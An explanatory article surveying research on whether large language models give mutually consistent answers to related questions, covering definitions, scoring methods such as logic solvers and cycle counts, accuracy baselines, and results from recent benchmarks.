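# Do large language models give consistent answers to related questions about the same thing?

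## What does it mean for a model's answers to be consistent?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use these models to answer questions about documents, photographs, charts and general facts. A model that also takes images as input is called a vision-language model. People usually judge a model by how many questions it gets right. Consistency instead means that the model's answers could all be true together. A model can answer one question correctly and then contradict that answer when asked a closely related question.

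Suppose a bar chart shows that product A sold 40 units, B sold 55 and C sold 30. A model is asked for the three values and gives them correctly. When it is then asked whether A or B sold more, it answers A, which contradicts the values it just gave.

The model answered three of the four questions correctly, so its per-question accuracy, the share of single questions answered correctly, is 75%. It had already given all the information needed to avoid its one mistake. The four questions form a question set, which is a group of questions about one subject whose answers constrain one another by logic, arithmetic or meaning. Each answer binds the model to a statement, called a commitment. A contradiction is two or more commitments that cannot all be true together. Here the contradiction involves three commitments (A sold 40, B sold 55, A sold more than B). Any two of them can be true together,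 so checking answers only in pairs would miss it.

In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) translate each answer into a logical formula and check whether the formulas are jointly satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible state of affairs makes all of them true. An answer of "unknown" adds no formula, so a model could avoid every contradiction by always answering "unknown". This is one reason to report accuracy alongside set-level consistency, the share of question sets whose answers contain no contradiction.

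It also matters whether the model can see its earlier answers. In separate queries, each question goes into a new conversation with the chart attached, so the model cannot see what it answered before. In a shared conversation, the earlier answers stay visible. A model that has just written "A: 40, B: 55" can use those values to compare A and B. But as Salla and colleagues point out, an early error may also spread to later answers.

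### Right answers and consistent answers

Whether the comparison is right and whether it fits the model's own readings are two separate matters, so the chart allows four outcomes.

| Reading of A | Reading of B | Which sold more? | The comparison is | The answers together are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | B | right | consistent |
| 40 | 55 | A | wrong | inconsistent |
| 60 | 45 | A | wrong | consistent |
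| 60 | 45 | B | right | inconsistent |

In the row with readings of 60 and 45 and the answer A, the readings and the answer are all wrong, but they are consistent with each other. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a model might describe a world where every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square meter. The model's answers about that world need not contradict each other, but they would all be useless. An ordinary test would miss the inconsistency in the last row, because a grader who asked only for the comparison would give full marks even though the model's own readings imply the opposite answer. The model may have guessed, or it may have judged the height of the bars correctly and misread the scale.

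Correct answers about the same chart cannot contradict each other, because they are all true of that chart. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one answer is wrong, even without an answer key, though it does not show which one. Consistent answers can still be wrong. If the model had misread C as 35, for example, none of the other questions could have exposed the mistake.

Studies differ in how they separate correctness from consistency. *SOrT-ing VQA Models* (2020), a paper on answering questions about images, sorts pairs of questions into four groups by whether a model got the main question and a simpler sub-question right. Pairs with two wrong answers all go in one group, whether or not the answers agree with each other. Salla and colleagues include the source material among the statements that must fit together, so a misreading of 60 would contradict the chart, and the row where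 all the answers are wrong but agree would count as inconsistent.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, are stricter still, counting a family of five logically linked questions as consistent only if the model answers all five correctly. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in April 2026 without its optional reasoning mode, and it got 98.9% of the 350 base questions right but only 60.3% of the families. The strict definition makes little difference here. Because so few base answers were wrong, the model must have answered the base question correctly and a linked question incorrectly in at least 38% of the families, which is a contradiction on any definition.

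### Three properties that often share the name

If a model is asked in twenty fresh conversations whether A outsold B and says yes every time, its answer is repeatable, and many papers would call it consistent. But all twenty answers contradict the model's own readings of 40 for A and 55 for B.

Recent models do well on repeatability, at least where a question has a clear answer. For *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) wrote 175 questions meant to be neither ambiguous nor a matter of indifference. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model sort the replies into mutually incompatible positions. Replies from OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models fell into about 1.06 positions per question on average, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring inconsistencies and do not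 offer the figure as proof that the models are coherent. The test also doesn't address the chart problem, because it doesn't require answers to different questions to fit together.

Majority voting over samples means asking a model the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. The literature usually calls this "self-consistency", but the name can mislead because, as Salla and colleagues note, voting on each question separately can leave the set of answers inconsistent. Voting this way can even create a contradiction that no single conversation contained. Suppose a model ranks the three products in three conversations, from best seller to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is coherent, but the majority places A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by two to one. In voting theory, this is called Condorcet's paradox. Lin and colleagues instead use "self-consistency"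 for the absence of contradictions between related answers, which is close to what set-level consistency means here.

A second property is giving the same answer when a question is paraphrased, for example from "Did A outsell B?" to "Were A's sales higher than B's?" Models are less consistent on this than average scores suggest. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, from the very small Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, several wordings of the same factual and mathematical questions, with randomness in the models' output turned off. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, because the questions a model newly got wrong under a different wording were offset by others it newly got right. Yet in the worst case, 47% of the paraphrase groups contained conflicting answers.

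A pair of paraphrases is the smallest possible question set, and its only constraint is that the answers match. Recognizing the same question in new words doesn't require inference, whereas going from "40" and "55" to "B sold more" does. Gu and Chen's results show how much performance on the two can differ. GPT-5.4-mini answered both versions correctly in 98.7% of cases when the new version only changed the grammar, but in 72.4% when it replaced a statement such as "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with its logical equivalent, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

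Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested how well three kinds of stability predict whether an answer is correct. They checked whether the answer stays the same when the question is repeated, when it is paraphrased, and when an irrelevant sentence is placed before it. On arithmetic word problems, averaged over 16 models, repeated asking scored 0.861, paraphrase 0.841 and the irrelevant sentence 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. The three measures overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable.

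People also call a model consistent when it keeps its answer after a user objects, and answers that change under pressure are a large subject of their own. But a model sometimes has to change an answer to make its answers agree with each other. Suppose it reads 40 for A and 55 for B but claims that A sold more. If a user points to the two readings and the model withdraws its claim, its answers become consistent with each other even though it gave in to the objection.

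### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The pick normally involves chance, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

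Operators can remove the randomness in choosing tokens by always taking the most probable one, but even then commercial services do not give identical output every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the differences mainly to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, and that order affects the result.

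None of these steps looks up what the model answered elsewhere. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". A conversation works because each new request includes the earlier messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for Claude, its model, and adds that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude. A tester can therefore write a false reading of the chart into the model's side of the conversation and see how the model answers next.

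One partial exception is ChatGPT, which can draw on a user's past chats, though according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, it does not remember every detail. This kind of memory gives the model more text to work from, but does not make it check a new answer against the old ones and reject it if they conflict.

Two separate queries about the chart share only the chart and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. If the answers agree, it is because the same weights happened to produce compatible answers to two different questions about the same chart. In a shared conversation, the input also includes the earlier answers, and "A: 40, B: 55" ought to make "B" a much more probable reply, though "A" is still possible.

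### Where the idea came from

The chart example derives from an earlier one about a rose. In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) argued that a system that answers "red" when asked the color of a rose should lose marks for answering "no" to "Is the rose red?" They wrote rules that use an existing question and answer to generate new questions with implied answers. If the answer to "What room is this?" is "bathroom", then the answer to "Is this a bathroom?" and "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" must be yes, and the answer to "Is this a kitchen?" must be no. To check the rules, they showed people the original question and answer without the picture and asked them the implied questions. People answered 99% of these questions, and 97% of their answers were correct.

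Ribeiro and colleagues tested seven systems, three for images and four for text, which averaged 75% consistency or less. All are far older and more limited than current language models. One image system answered that a photograph showed one bird, then answered "no" when asked whether there was one bird, "yes" when asked whether there were two, and "no" when asked whether there were any. After a correct count of one, the three image systems answered questions of the form "Are there 2 birds?" consistently between 22% and 35% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, in which numbers were common in answers but very rare in questions. Adding implied questions to the training data raised the image systems' consistency to about 95% on questions generated by the same rules. But the systems had mostly learned the style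 of question those rules produced, and on implied questions written by people, their consistency rose only from 72–74% to 76–78%.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gave research on paraphrases its modern form. Elazar and colleagues assembled 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." should end in the same television network. BERT-large, the most consistent of the models they tried, gave matching answers for 61% of the pairs. They noted that nothing in the training of such models explicitly aims at consistency, and that consistent answers need not be correct. Their baseline, a program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, was 100% consistent and 23% accurate.

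The field has grown since then, but its terms are still unsettled. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency; some papers use the word without defining it. They distinguish formal from informal consistency. Formal consistency includes logical consistency, which has several subtypes that the chart can illustrate. Negational consistency requires opposite answers to "Did A outsell B?" and "Did A fail to outsell B?" Symmetric consistency requires the same judgment when the two inputs are swapped, such as whether A and B sold the same amount and whether B and A did. Transitive consistency requires a model that ranks B above A and A above C to rank B above C. Semantic consistency, which is the paraphrase property, requires the same answer to questions with the same meaning.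 Informal consistency covers whatever does not reduce to rules of logic, such as applying the same moral values or social norms across similar situations.

Novikova and colleagues also distinguish two ways of testing consistency, varying the input and sampling many outputs from the same input. They caution that highly random sampling can make a model look less consistent than it is, because it produces words the model would otherwise rarely use.

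Their survey covers text-only models and dates interest in other kinds of material to 2022, mostly in image generators. It overlooks the 2019 work with photographs of birds and bathrooms. Its main account of the field also leaves out tasks like the bar chart, where a model must read a picture and then reason from what it has read.

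## How are contradictions drawn out and scored?

A tester finds contradictions by asking a model questions whose answers constrain one another, working out what each answer implies, and checking whether the implications can all be true together. A bad choice at any step can make consistent answers look contradictory or hide a real contradiction.

### Choosing the material and writing the questions

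The questions can be about real or invented material, and Lin and colleagues used both. They asked models to compare the birth dates of historical figures and the locations of American cities, and they also made up a map of 20 unnamed places and a family tree of 11 people. A model may contradict itself about real facts, such as two poets' birth dates, because it recalls them poorly. Recall matters much less with invented material because the prompt contains all the information the model needs.

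A program can also generate invented material in any quantity. *LogiConBench* builds its questions from automatically generated graphs of logical statements, so the correct labels come with them. The best models already score above 95% on older tests of logical consistency, but generated questions can be made harder. The drawback is unnatural wording. Gu and Chen fill in templates, which produces some questions about whether it is "NOT the case that it is NOT true" that cats are mammals. A model may misread that sentence and still answer every ordinary question about cats consistently.

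The questions then need rules that connect their answers. *Time as Structure* (2026), a test on legal deadlines, has six questions per case, including the date of a claim, the deadline, the number of days late and whether the claim was in time. The number of days late must equal the claim date minus the deadline, and the verdict on whether the claim was in time must match the sign of that number. A separate rule compares the verdict with the answer to a reworded version of the same question. If a model breaks only that rule, the problem is sensitivity to wording rather than arithmetic. The test leaves out a rule that follows from the others because counting it would inflate the number of independent checks.

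Scores also depend on which answers models are allowed to give. Gu and Chen let models reply "cannot be determined". In April 2026, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort gave that reply to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", and it was wrong every time. It answered every question correctly in only 20% of question families, compared with 92% without reasoning. Salla and colleagues, however, treat "unknown" as no commitment, so under their method a family whose only mistakes were such replies would contain no contradiction.

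### Separate queries or a shared conversation

Separate queries keep the model from copying its earlier answers, but they also allow more random variation. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly. Small models typically answered only 50% to 85% of the questions consistently, while medium-sized models seemed much steadier. If a model might answer the same question differently next time, a conflict between two related answers is weak evidence of how it connects them. Repeating each question shows how much of the conflict comes from random variation.

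The way a test is run can also link a model's answers to separate queries. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model that takes the same test many times tends to get certain questions right or wrong together. In 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed (the number that determines the random choice of tokens), Ali detected no such pattern. A pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a seed, because the same random numbers pushed the model toward the same answer letter on many questions. Putting the same worked examples before every question in a pass had a similar effect, and Llama-3-8B copied the letters of the example answers. These models had at most 8 billion weights, and the method would often miss a link among only a few questions.

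In a shared conversation, the order of the questions can change the result, because an early mistake stays in the context when the model answers later questions. Salla and colleagues therefore test question sets both with and without an order. A tester can also put all the questions into a single prompt, and *Time as Structure* compares this method with separate queries. A good score on a single prompt shows that a model can make its answers agree when it writes them together, but not that they would agree across separate conversations.

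### Turning answers into commitments

It is harder to tell what a model is claiming in free text than in a yes-or-no answer, because the model can mention a statement without asserting it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a case where this ruined a result. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one of them had instructions that named the wrong destination. A model judge flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task said Barcelona, the judge counted that as an error, even though the planner was correctly pointing out a mistake.

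According to that judge's labels, letting agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 read each other's messages raised their error score by 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rodrigues then had three other models relabel the saved outputs, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. The difference shrank to −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. No human has checked these labels yet, but a judge could mistake a mentioned value for an asserted one in any shared conversation. For example, a model that writes "I read A as 60 earlier, but it is 40" mentions both values but asserts only 40.

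Salla and colleagues have the tested model translate its own answers into logical formulas. Two people checked a sample and judged between 91% and 95% of the translations correct, depending on the type of material. The faulty ones mostly contained irrelevant variables or left out a step. The software treats a failed translation as "unknown", which can make the model look more consistent than it is, because dropping a commitment can hide a contradiction but cannot create one.

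### Checking by rule, solver or judge

Where experts have written down how the answers to related questions connect, a simple program can check whether a model's answers are consistent. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the standard procedure for judging whether a clinical trial's design could have biased its result. Reviewers answer 22 detailed questions, and a fixed decision map turns their answers into a risk level for each of five areas. Huang and colleagues ran each model's answers through the map and compared the resulting risk level with the one the model gave directly. The two matched in 87.6% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.7% for GPT 5.1 and 60.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. This check needs no medical answer key, but it covers only the rules in the map.

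A logic solver is a more general program that searches for a state of affairs in which all the formulas hold, or proves that none exists, so it also finds conflicts that involve many answers at once. Its result can be wrong if the formulas misrepresent the answers, and it can run out of time. Salla and colleagues stop it after 30 seconds and treat the result as "unknown", which again favors the model.

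A model judge can handle any text, including text that is hard to turn into formulas, but it makes mistakes. *LogicGraph* (2026) compared model judges with a checker that uses a model to translate each step and a theorem prover to verify it. The checker agreed with human experts more often, even though the judges were given a reference answer. The comparison tested whether proofs were valid, so it is only indirect evidence about contradictions.

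### Scoring with a logic solver

Salla and colleagues call the source material for a question set a "case file". It consists of premises P, which they write as a formula φ(P). The answer to question number i adds a commitment ψᵢ. If the model says that the premises entail a statement, the commitment is the statement itself. If it says that they contradict the statement, the commitment is its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing. After t questions, the "belief state" is everything so far joined by "and":

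Bₜ = φ(P) ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ ψₜ

The answers are consistent as long as everything in the belief state can be true at once. Suppose a case file about the three products from the bar chart gives only two facts: A sold 40 units, and B and C together sold 85. The model labels each of three statements as entailed by these facts.

| Step | Statement | Added to the belief state | Satisfiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
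| 0 | (premises only) | A = 40, B + C = 85 | yes |
| 1 | The three together sold 125 units | A + B + C = 125 | yes |
| 2 | B sold more than 50 units | B > 50 | yes, for example B = 55 and C = 30 |
| 3 | C sold more than A | C > 40 | no, because B > 50 leaves fewer than 35 for C |

The first answer is correct. The other two should have been "unknown", because the premises don't determine whether either statement is true. Either statement could be true, but they can't both be.

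Set-level consistency depends only on the last line, so this set counts as inconsistent. Contradiction density is the share of steps at which the belief state goes from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, here one in three. Adding statements cannot remove a contradiction, so this change can happen only once per set unless the tester corrects an answer. Without corrections, a set with two unrelated contradictions has the same density as a set of the same length with one.

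Revision cost captures that difference. It is the smallest number of commitments that would have to change to make the belief state satisfiable again. In the example, the revision cost is one, because changing either the second or the third answer to "unknown" is enough. Revision cost can therefore be lower than the number of errors, since the model made two mistakes here.

Salla and colleagues also measure how long a set stays consistent, as the share of steps with a satisfiable belief state. The example scores two thirds. If the question about the total came last, the same answers would score one third, because the contradiction would appear at the second step. Without checking or repair, the five open-weight models they studied most closely, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, stayed consistent to the end in 46% to 56% of sets.

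### Scoring an order

Lin and colleagues score only whether a model's comparisons fit into a single order. They ask the model about one pair at a time, for example which of two artworks came out first, and draw each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, all the items can be placed on a line with every arrow pointing forward. This is impossible if the arrows form a cycle, a chain that leads back to its start.

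Suppose a model says that A came before B, B before C, and C before A. Together, these answers imply that A came before itself. Reversing the third answer removes the contradiction and gives the order A, B, C. One reversal among three pairs gives an inconsistency score of 33%. Reversing the first answer instead would give the order B, C, A and the same score, so the score does not show which answer is wrong.

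In the experiments, Lin and colleagues asked about each pair in both directions, which gives two arrows per pair, but they still divided the number of reversals by the number of pairs. A score of 100% therefore means reversing half the arrows. GPT-4o's score of 4.2% on 20 artworks corresponds to 8 reversals among 380 answers. Finding the smallest possible number of reversals takes too long for large sets, so they estimated it. They ranked the items by how many arrows point at them and counted the arrows that run against the ranking. This estimate can overstate the inconsistency. A second method, which moves the items along a line until their positions fit the answers as well as possible, gave very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.98.

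Other cycle scores give very different percentages. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures the share of all groups of three items that form a cycle, which is 100% in the example. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) counts backward arrows in models' preferences among numbers, cities and names. It compares these counts with those from 50 graphs whose arrows point in random directions, to show what random answers would score.

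Lin and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows five of them, with lower numbers being better.

| Model | Release dates of artworks | Birth dates of early figures | Chained positions (east–west / north–south) | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 72.7% / 72.2% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 0.0% / 3.2% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 26.7% / 26.2% | 9.8% |
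| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 70.4% / 80.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 76.2% / 76.9% | 68.6% |

The two date columns show the reversal score just described, for questions the models had to answer from memory. GPT-4o did better on these than o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the chained-positions task, the prompt gives each place's position only relative to the previous one, so comparing two distant places means adding up many steps. On this task, o4-mini made almost no mistakes, while GPT-4o failed badly. Neither model made any mistakes when the prompt gave coordinates instead. The kinship task gives ten family relations and asks for all the others.

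Lin and colleagues call all these numbers inconsistency, but in the last two columns the facts given in the prompt determine every answer, and their formula counts conflicts with those facts, which makes it an ordinary error rate. GPT-4o's 72.7% shows that it could not follow the chain, not how often its answers contradicted each other. Some of its answers may well have done so, as DeepSeek-R1's did when it made the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

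Lin and colleagues identified several sources of inconsistency from individual replies. Models gave the same event different dates in different answers, were biased toward the word "before" over "after", or compared two items in reverse order and failed to switch the result back. Many also made errors with negative longitudes. A separate test put contradictory positions in the prompt and allowed the model to point out the contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 15% of cases and o4-mini in 99%.

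### How accuracy affects consistency

Correct answers never contradict each other, so a more accurate model will usually look more consistent even if it is no better at connecting its answers. To tell whether a consistency score measures anything beyond accuracy, a tester needs to know what score accuracy alone would produce. If each answer is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, all the answers in a set of k questions are correct with probability pᵏ. At 90% accuracy and five questions per set, that probability is 59%.

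Errors on related questions need not be independent. Suppose a model answers five questions about each of 100 charts and gets 100 of the 500 answers wrong. Its accuracy is 80% however the errors are distributed, but the number of charts it gets entirely right can range from 0, if it makes one error on every chart, to 80, if all the errors are on the same 20 charts.

| Where the 100 errors fall | Charts with five correct answers |
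|---|---|
| One in every chart | 0 |
| At random | about 33 |
| All five answers in 20 charts | 80 |

The last row shows what to expect from a model that bases all its answers on a single misreading of the chart. If it reads product A's value as 60 instead of 40, it will get that value wrong, place A above B, name A as the best seller, and overstate both the total and A's lead over C. All five answers are wrong, but they are consistent because they follow from the same misreading. If all its errors were like this, the model would be 80% accurate and never contradict itself. A share of fully correct sets well above pᵏ therefore suggests that errors have a common source, though it can also mean that some charts are harder than others.

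*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports that GPT-4.1 answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly and was consistent on 46.7% of the question sets. The sets average 3.9 questions each, so if errors were independent, about 49% of the sets would be entirely correct. Independent errors would therefore explain nearly all of the 36-point gap between the two scores.

In the medical test, only 45.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessments were consistent from start to finish, which Huang and colleagues describe as a severe compounding of errors. The risk levels it gave matched the decision map in 58.5% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the area. If the mismatches in the five areas were independent, about 47% of assessments would have none, which is the product of the five rates. Using the average rate of 87.6% for every area would give about 52%, which is too high because unequal rates have a smaller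 product than equal rates with the same average. For example, 100% and 50% multiply to 50%, while two rates of 75% multiply to 56%.

The calculation has to use the accuracy on all the questions in a set. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of Gu and Chen's base questions correctly. Using that figure would give a prediction of 95% of families entirely correct, but the actual share was 60.3%, mainly because some of the reworded questions were much harder.

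Errors cluster far more when the questions are nearly identical. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested 30 items from legal documents under 12 conditions each. JEV, a system for reading such documents, and the small model Qwen-3.5-9B both had an accuracy of about 79%. If their errors were independent, each would get about two items right under all 12 conditions, but JEV got 23 and Qwen got 18. Wrong answers can also be stable. In 77.7% of the consistent but incorrect cases examined in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the model gave the identical wrong answer to all three variants of a question. These results show that a model can reliably repeat an answer, but not that it reasons from the same understanding of a subject across different questions.

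Improving a model's factual accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. Lin and colleagues trained two small models on the dates and locations in their tests. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the dates of artworks rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency when comparing those dates fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Qwen2-7B's accuracy on city locations rose by 5 points, while its inconsistency rose by 16.

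### Comparing models at equal accuracy

A more careful method compares answers only with others that are equally accurate. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions in up to 13 languages and checked whether the answers agreed across languages. They wanted to know whether letting a model work through a question in other languages made its answers more consistent, or only more often correct. Their wider study covers six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

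They sorted each pair of answers into one of three groups: both correct, one correct, or both wrong. Within each group, they measured how often the answers agreed under the ordinary method, in which the model answers directly in the language of the question. They then applied those rates to the share of pairs in each group under the new method. Suppose the ordinary answers agree in 95% of pairs where both are correct, 5% where one is, and 40% where neither is. If the new method's shares are 65%, 20% and 15%, its expected consistency is 0.65 × 95% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.15 × 40%, or about 69%. Any consistency above that level is a gain that accuracy does not explain.

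The ordinary method gave consistent answers in 49.8% of pairs. When the model explored each question in a fixed set of languages and combined the answers, consistency rose to 74.1%. Its accuracy alone would predict 68.1% consistency, so better accuracy explains about 18 points of the 24-point rise and leaves 6 unexplained. When the model reasoned only in the original language, the unexplained gain was 1.7 points. In two statistical tests that also hold the three groups fixed, these gains were very unlikely to be due to chance.

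Two correct answers to the same question should always agree, and a correct answer should never agree with a wrong one. Apart from errors by the model that judged the answers, the 6-point gain in consistency must therefore come from pairs where both answers were wrong, which now more often shared the same mistake. One likely reason is that the method consults the same set of languages whichever language the question came in, so it combines similar candidate answers each time. The test separates consistency from accuracy, but a gain can come from how the method selects answers rather than from better-connected knowledge in the model.

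## How often do models contradict themselves about a text or a set of facts?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report inconsistent answers in about 3% to more than half of question sets, depending on the model and the questions. The newest large models in these studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

### Six questions about a legal deadline

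*Time as Structure*, from August 2026, tests models on questions whose answers are dates and numbers, so contradictions are easy to see. A British employee usually has three months less one day to bring a claim over a dismissal, not counting time spent in compulsory conciliation. The paper uses six judgments from the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal, all more recent than the models' training data. One judgment falls under two laws, which makes seven cases.

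Besides the claim date, the deadline, the number of days late and the verdict, the questions covered the final day for bringing the claim and whether the claimant had complied with the time limit. Four rules connect the answers. The table shows how often three models broke each rule with each question in a separate query. The totals differ because some replies were unreadable.

| Rule | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 E4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
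|---|---|---|---|
| The last possible date is the deadline | 2 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Days late = claim date − deadline | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 4 |
| The verdict is "in time" exactly when days late is zero or less | 0 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 7 |
| The claimant complied exactly when the verdict is "in time" | 0 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |

GPT-5.4 contradicted itself in four of the seven cases. In all four, the number of days late did not match the dates it gave, and in two of them it also gave different dates for the deadline and the last possible day. But its verdict always agreed with its number of days late. For example, suppose a model answers in separate conversations that a claim arrived on May 20, that the deadline was May 10, and that the claim was 14 days late. All three answers fit the verdict "late", but the dates put the claim 10 days late, not 14. The model probably worked out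 the deadline again for each question and did not always arrive at the same date.

Putting all six questions into a single request eliminated contradictions in both GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model, but the consistent answers were no more likely to be right. GPT-5.4's correct verdicts fell from five to four. Gemma had contradicted itself in four of the five cases where all its answers were readable. In a single request, it did so in none of the seven, but its correct verdicts fell from four of six to two of seven.

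Seven cases are too few to establish a rate. At 95% confidence, four contradictions in seven cases are compatible with a true rate between about 18% and 90%, and none in seven is compatible with a true rate of up to 41%. The drop in GPT-5.4's correct verdicts is due to one case. The verdicts are also a weak measure because people appeal rulings that went against them, so a model may be able to guess the original outcome from the text of an appeal.

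Answering in one reply does not always prevent contradictions either. Llama 3.1 8B had both the claim date and the deadline in its own output but still got the subtraction wrong in all six cases that the researchers could check. In another experiment, they asked each model for a deadline, a verdict and its working in one reply. GPT-5.4's verdict contradicted its working in two of seven replies, and across all three sizes of GPT-5.4 this happened in six of 21. Each time, the working showed that the claim was late but the verdict was "in time", which is the more harmful mistake for a claimant. The reply format put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the models may have chosen a verdict before calculating. They may instead have calculated first and then misreported the result, and the data don't show which happened.

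The researchers also made 61 versions of each case by moving the dismissal date one day at a time across the point where the outcome changes. As the dismissal moves later, the verdict should switch from "late" to "in time" exactly once per series, or seven times across the seven series. Gemma 4 E4B switched 68 times and Llama 3.1 8B 117 times. Gemma's verdicts were correct in 65% of the versions and Llama's in 60%, but accuracy alone would not reveal that moving the date by a day could flip the verdict back and forth. GPT-5.4 did not take this test.

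### Hundreds of linked logic questions

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* has a much larger sample. Its test, ConsistencyBench, has 1,904 questions in 493 sets, covering six categories of formal and commonsense reasoning. A typical contradiction is to accept each step in a chain of inferences but reject the conclusion. GPT-4.1 did best of the 18 models, ahead of newer ones including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its per-question accuracy was 83.0%, and its set-level consistency was 46.7%. Across the models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points.

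As the previous section showed, independent errors would account for nearly all of GPT-4.1's gap. The interpretation of the small remainder depends on how a consistent set is defined. If every answer has to be correct, as in Gu and Chen's test, 46.7% of the sets were entirely correct. If the answers only have to be compatible with each other, the share of entirely correct sets is at most 46.7% and probably lower, because some consistent sets will contain mistakes that happen to agree. Under either definition, GPT-4.1's errors are not concentrated in a few sets, as they would be if its answers about each subject were based on one mistaken but coherent account.

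The widest gaps are harder to explain by accuracy alone. If errors were independent and all questions equally hard, the gap for sets of this size would peak at about 46 points, at an accuracy of about 62%. A gap of 57 points therefore suggests that some model's errors were spread across more sets than chance would predict. This can happen if most sets include one type of question that the model finds especially hard, as contrapositives were for GPT-5.4-mini in Gu and Chen's test. Scoring mistakes could have the same effect.

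Scores on the two tests are far apart, although both include contrapositives and chains of inference. In Gu and Chen's test, from April 2026, o4-mini answered every question correctly in 96.9% of the question families, compared with 89.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 86.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 86.6% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Even within that test, the rate depends on the type of question, so a single figure for how often GPT-5.4 contradicts itself would mostly reflect how many nested negations the test contains. GPT-5.4 failed 47 of the 350 families, and 25 of those failures came from the 50 families built on nested negations. It failed none of the 100 families on multi-step inference and De Morgan's laws, which govern how "not" combines with "and" and "or".

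*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* also proposes Consistency-Guided Decoding, a method that requires no training. It checks a model's answers to related questions using natural language inference, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It then repairs any conflicts. Across 17 models, the method raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 points and accuracy by an average of 2.8 points. GPT-4o's set-level consistency rose by 19.7 points.

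Higher accuracy may explain much of the gain in consistency. If errors are independent, raising accuracy from 83% to 85.8% increases the share of entirely correct sets by almost 7 points, and raising it from 70% to 72.8% adds about 4. The average improvement is therefore close to what a method would achieve by correcting a few wrong answers, even if the remaining answers fit together no better than before. GPT-4o's gain is probably too large to explain this way.

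A narrower test avoids some of these problems by counting only one kind of contradiction. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* introduces ECF-Bench, in which a model fails if it affirms a set of premises in separate queries and then denies a conclusion that logically follows from them. For example, a model might agree that all spaniels are dogs and that all dogs are mammals, but deny that all spaniels are mammals. A model that rejects one of the premises does not fail, even if the premise is true. The test has 3,200 groups of questions, and a logic solver confirmed the labels. The failure rates of seven models ranged from 17% to 58%, depending on the logical structure and the number of reasoning steps. Having models write out intermediate reasoning before answering, known as chain of thought, reduced failures but did not eliminate them.

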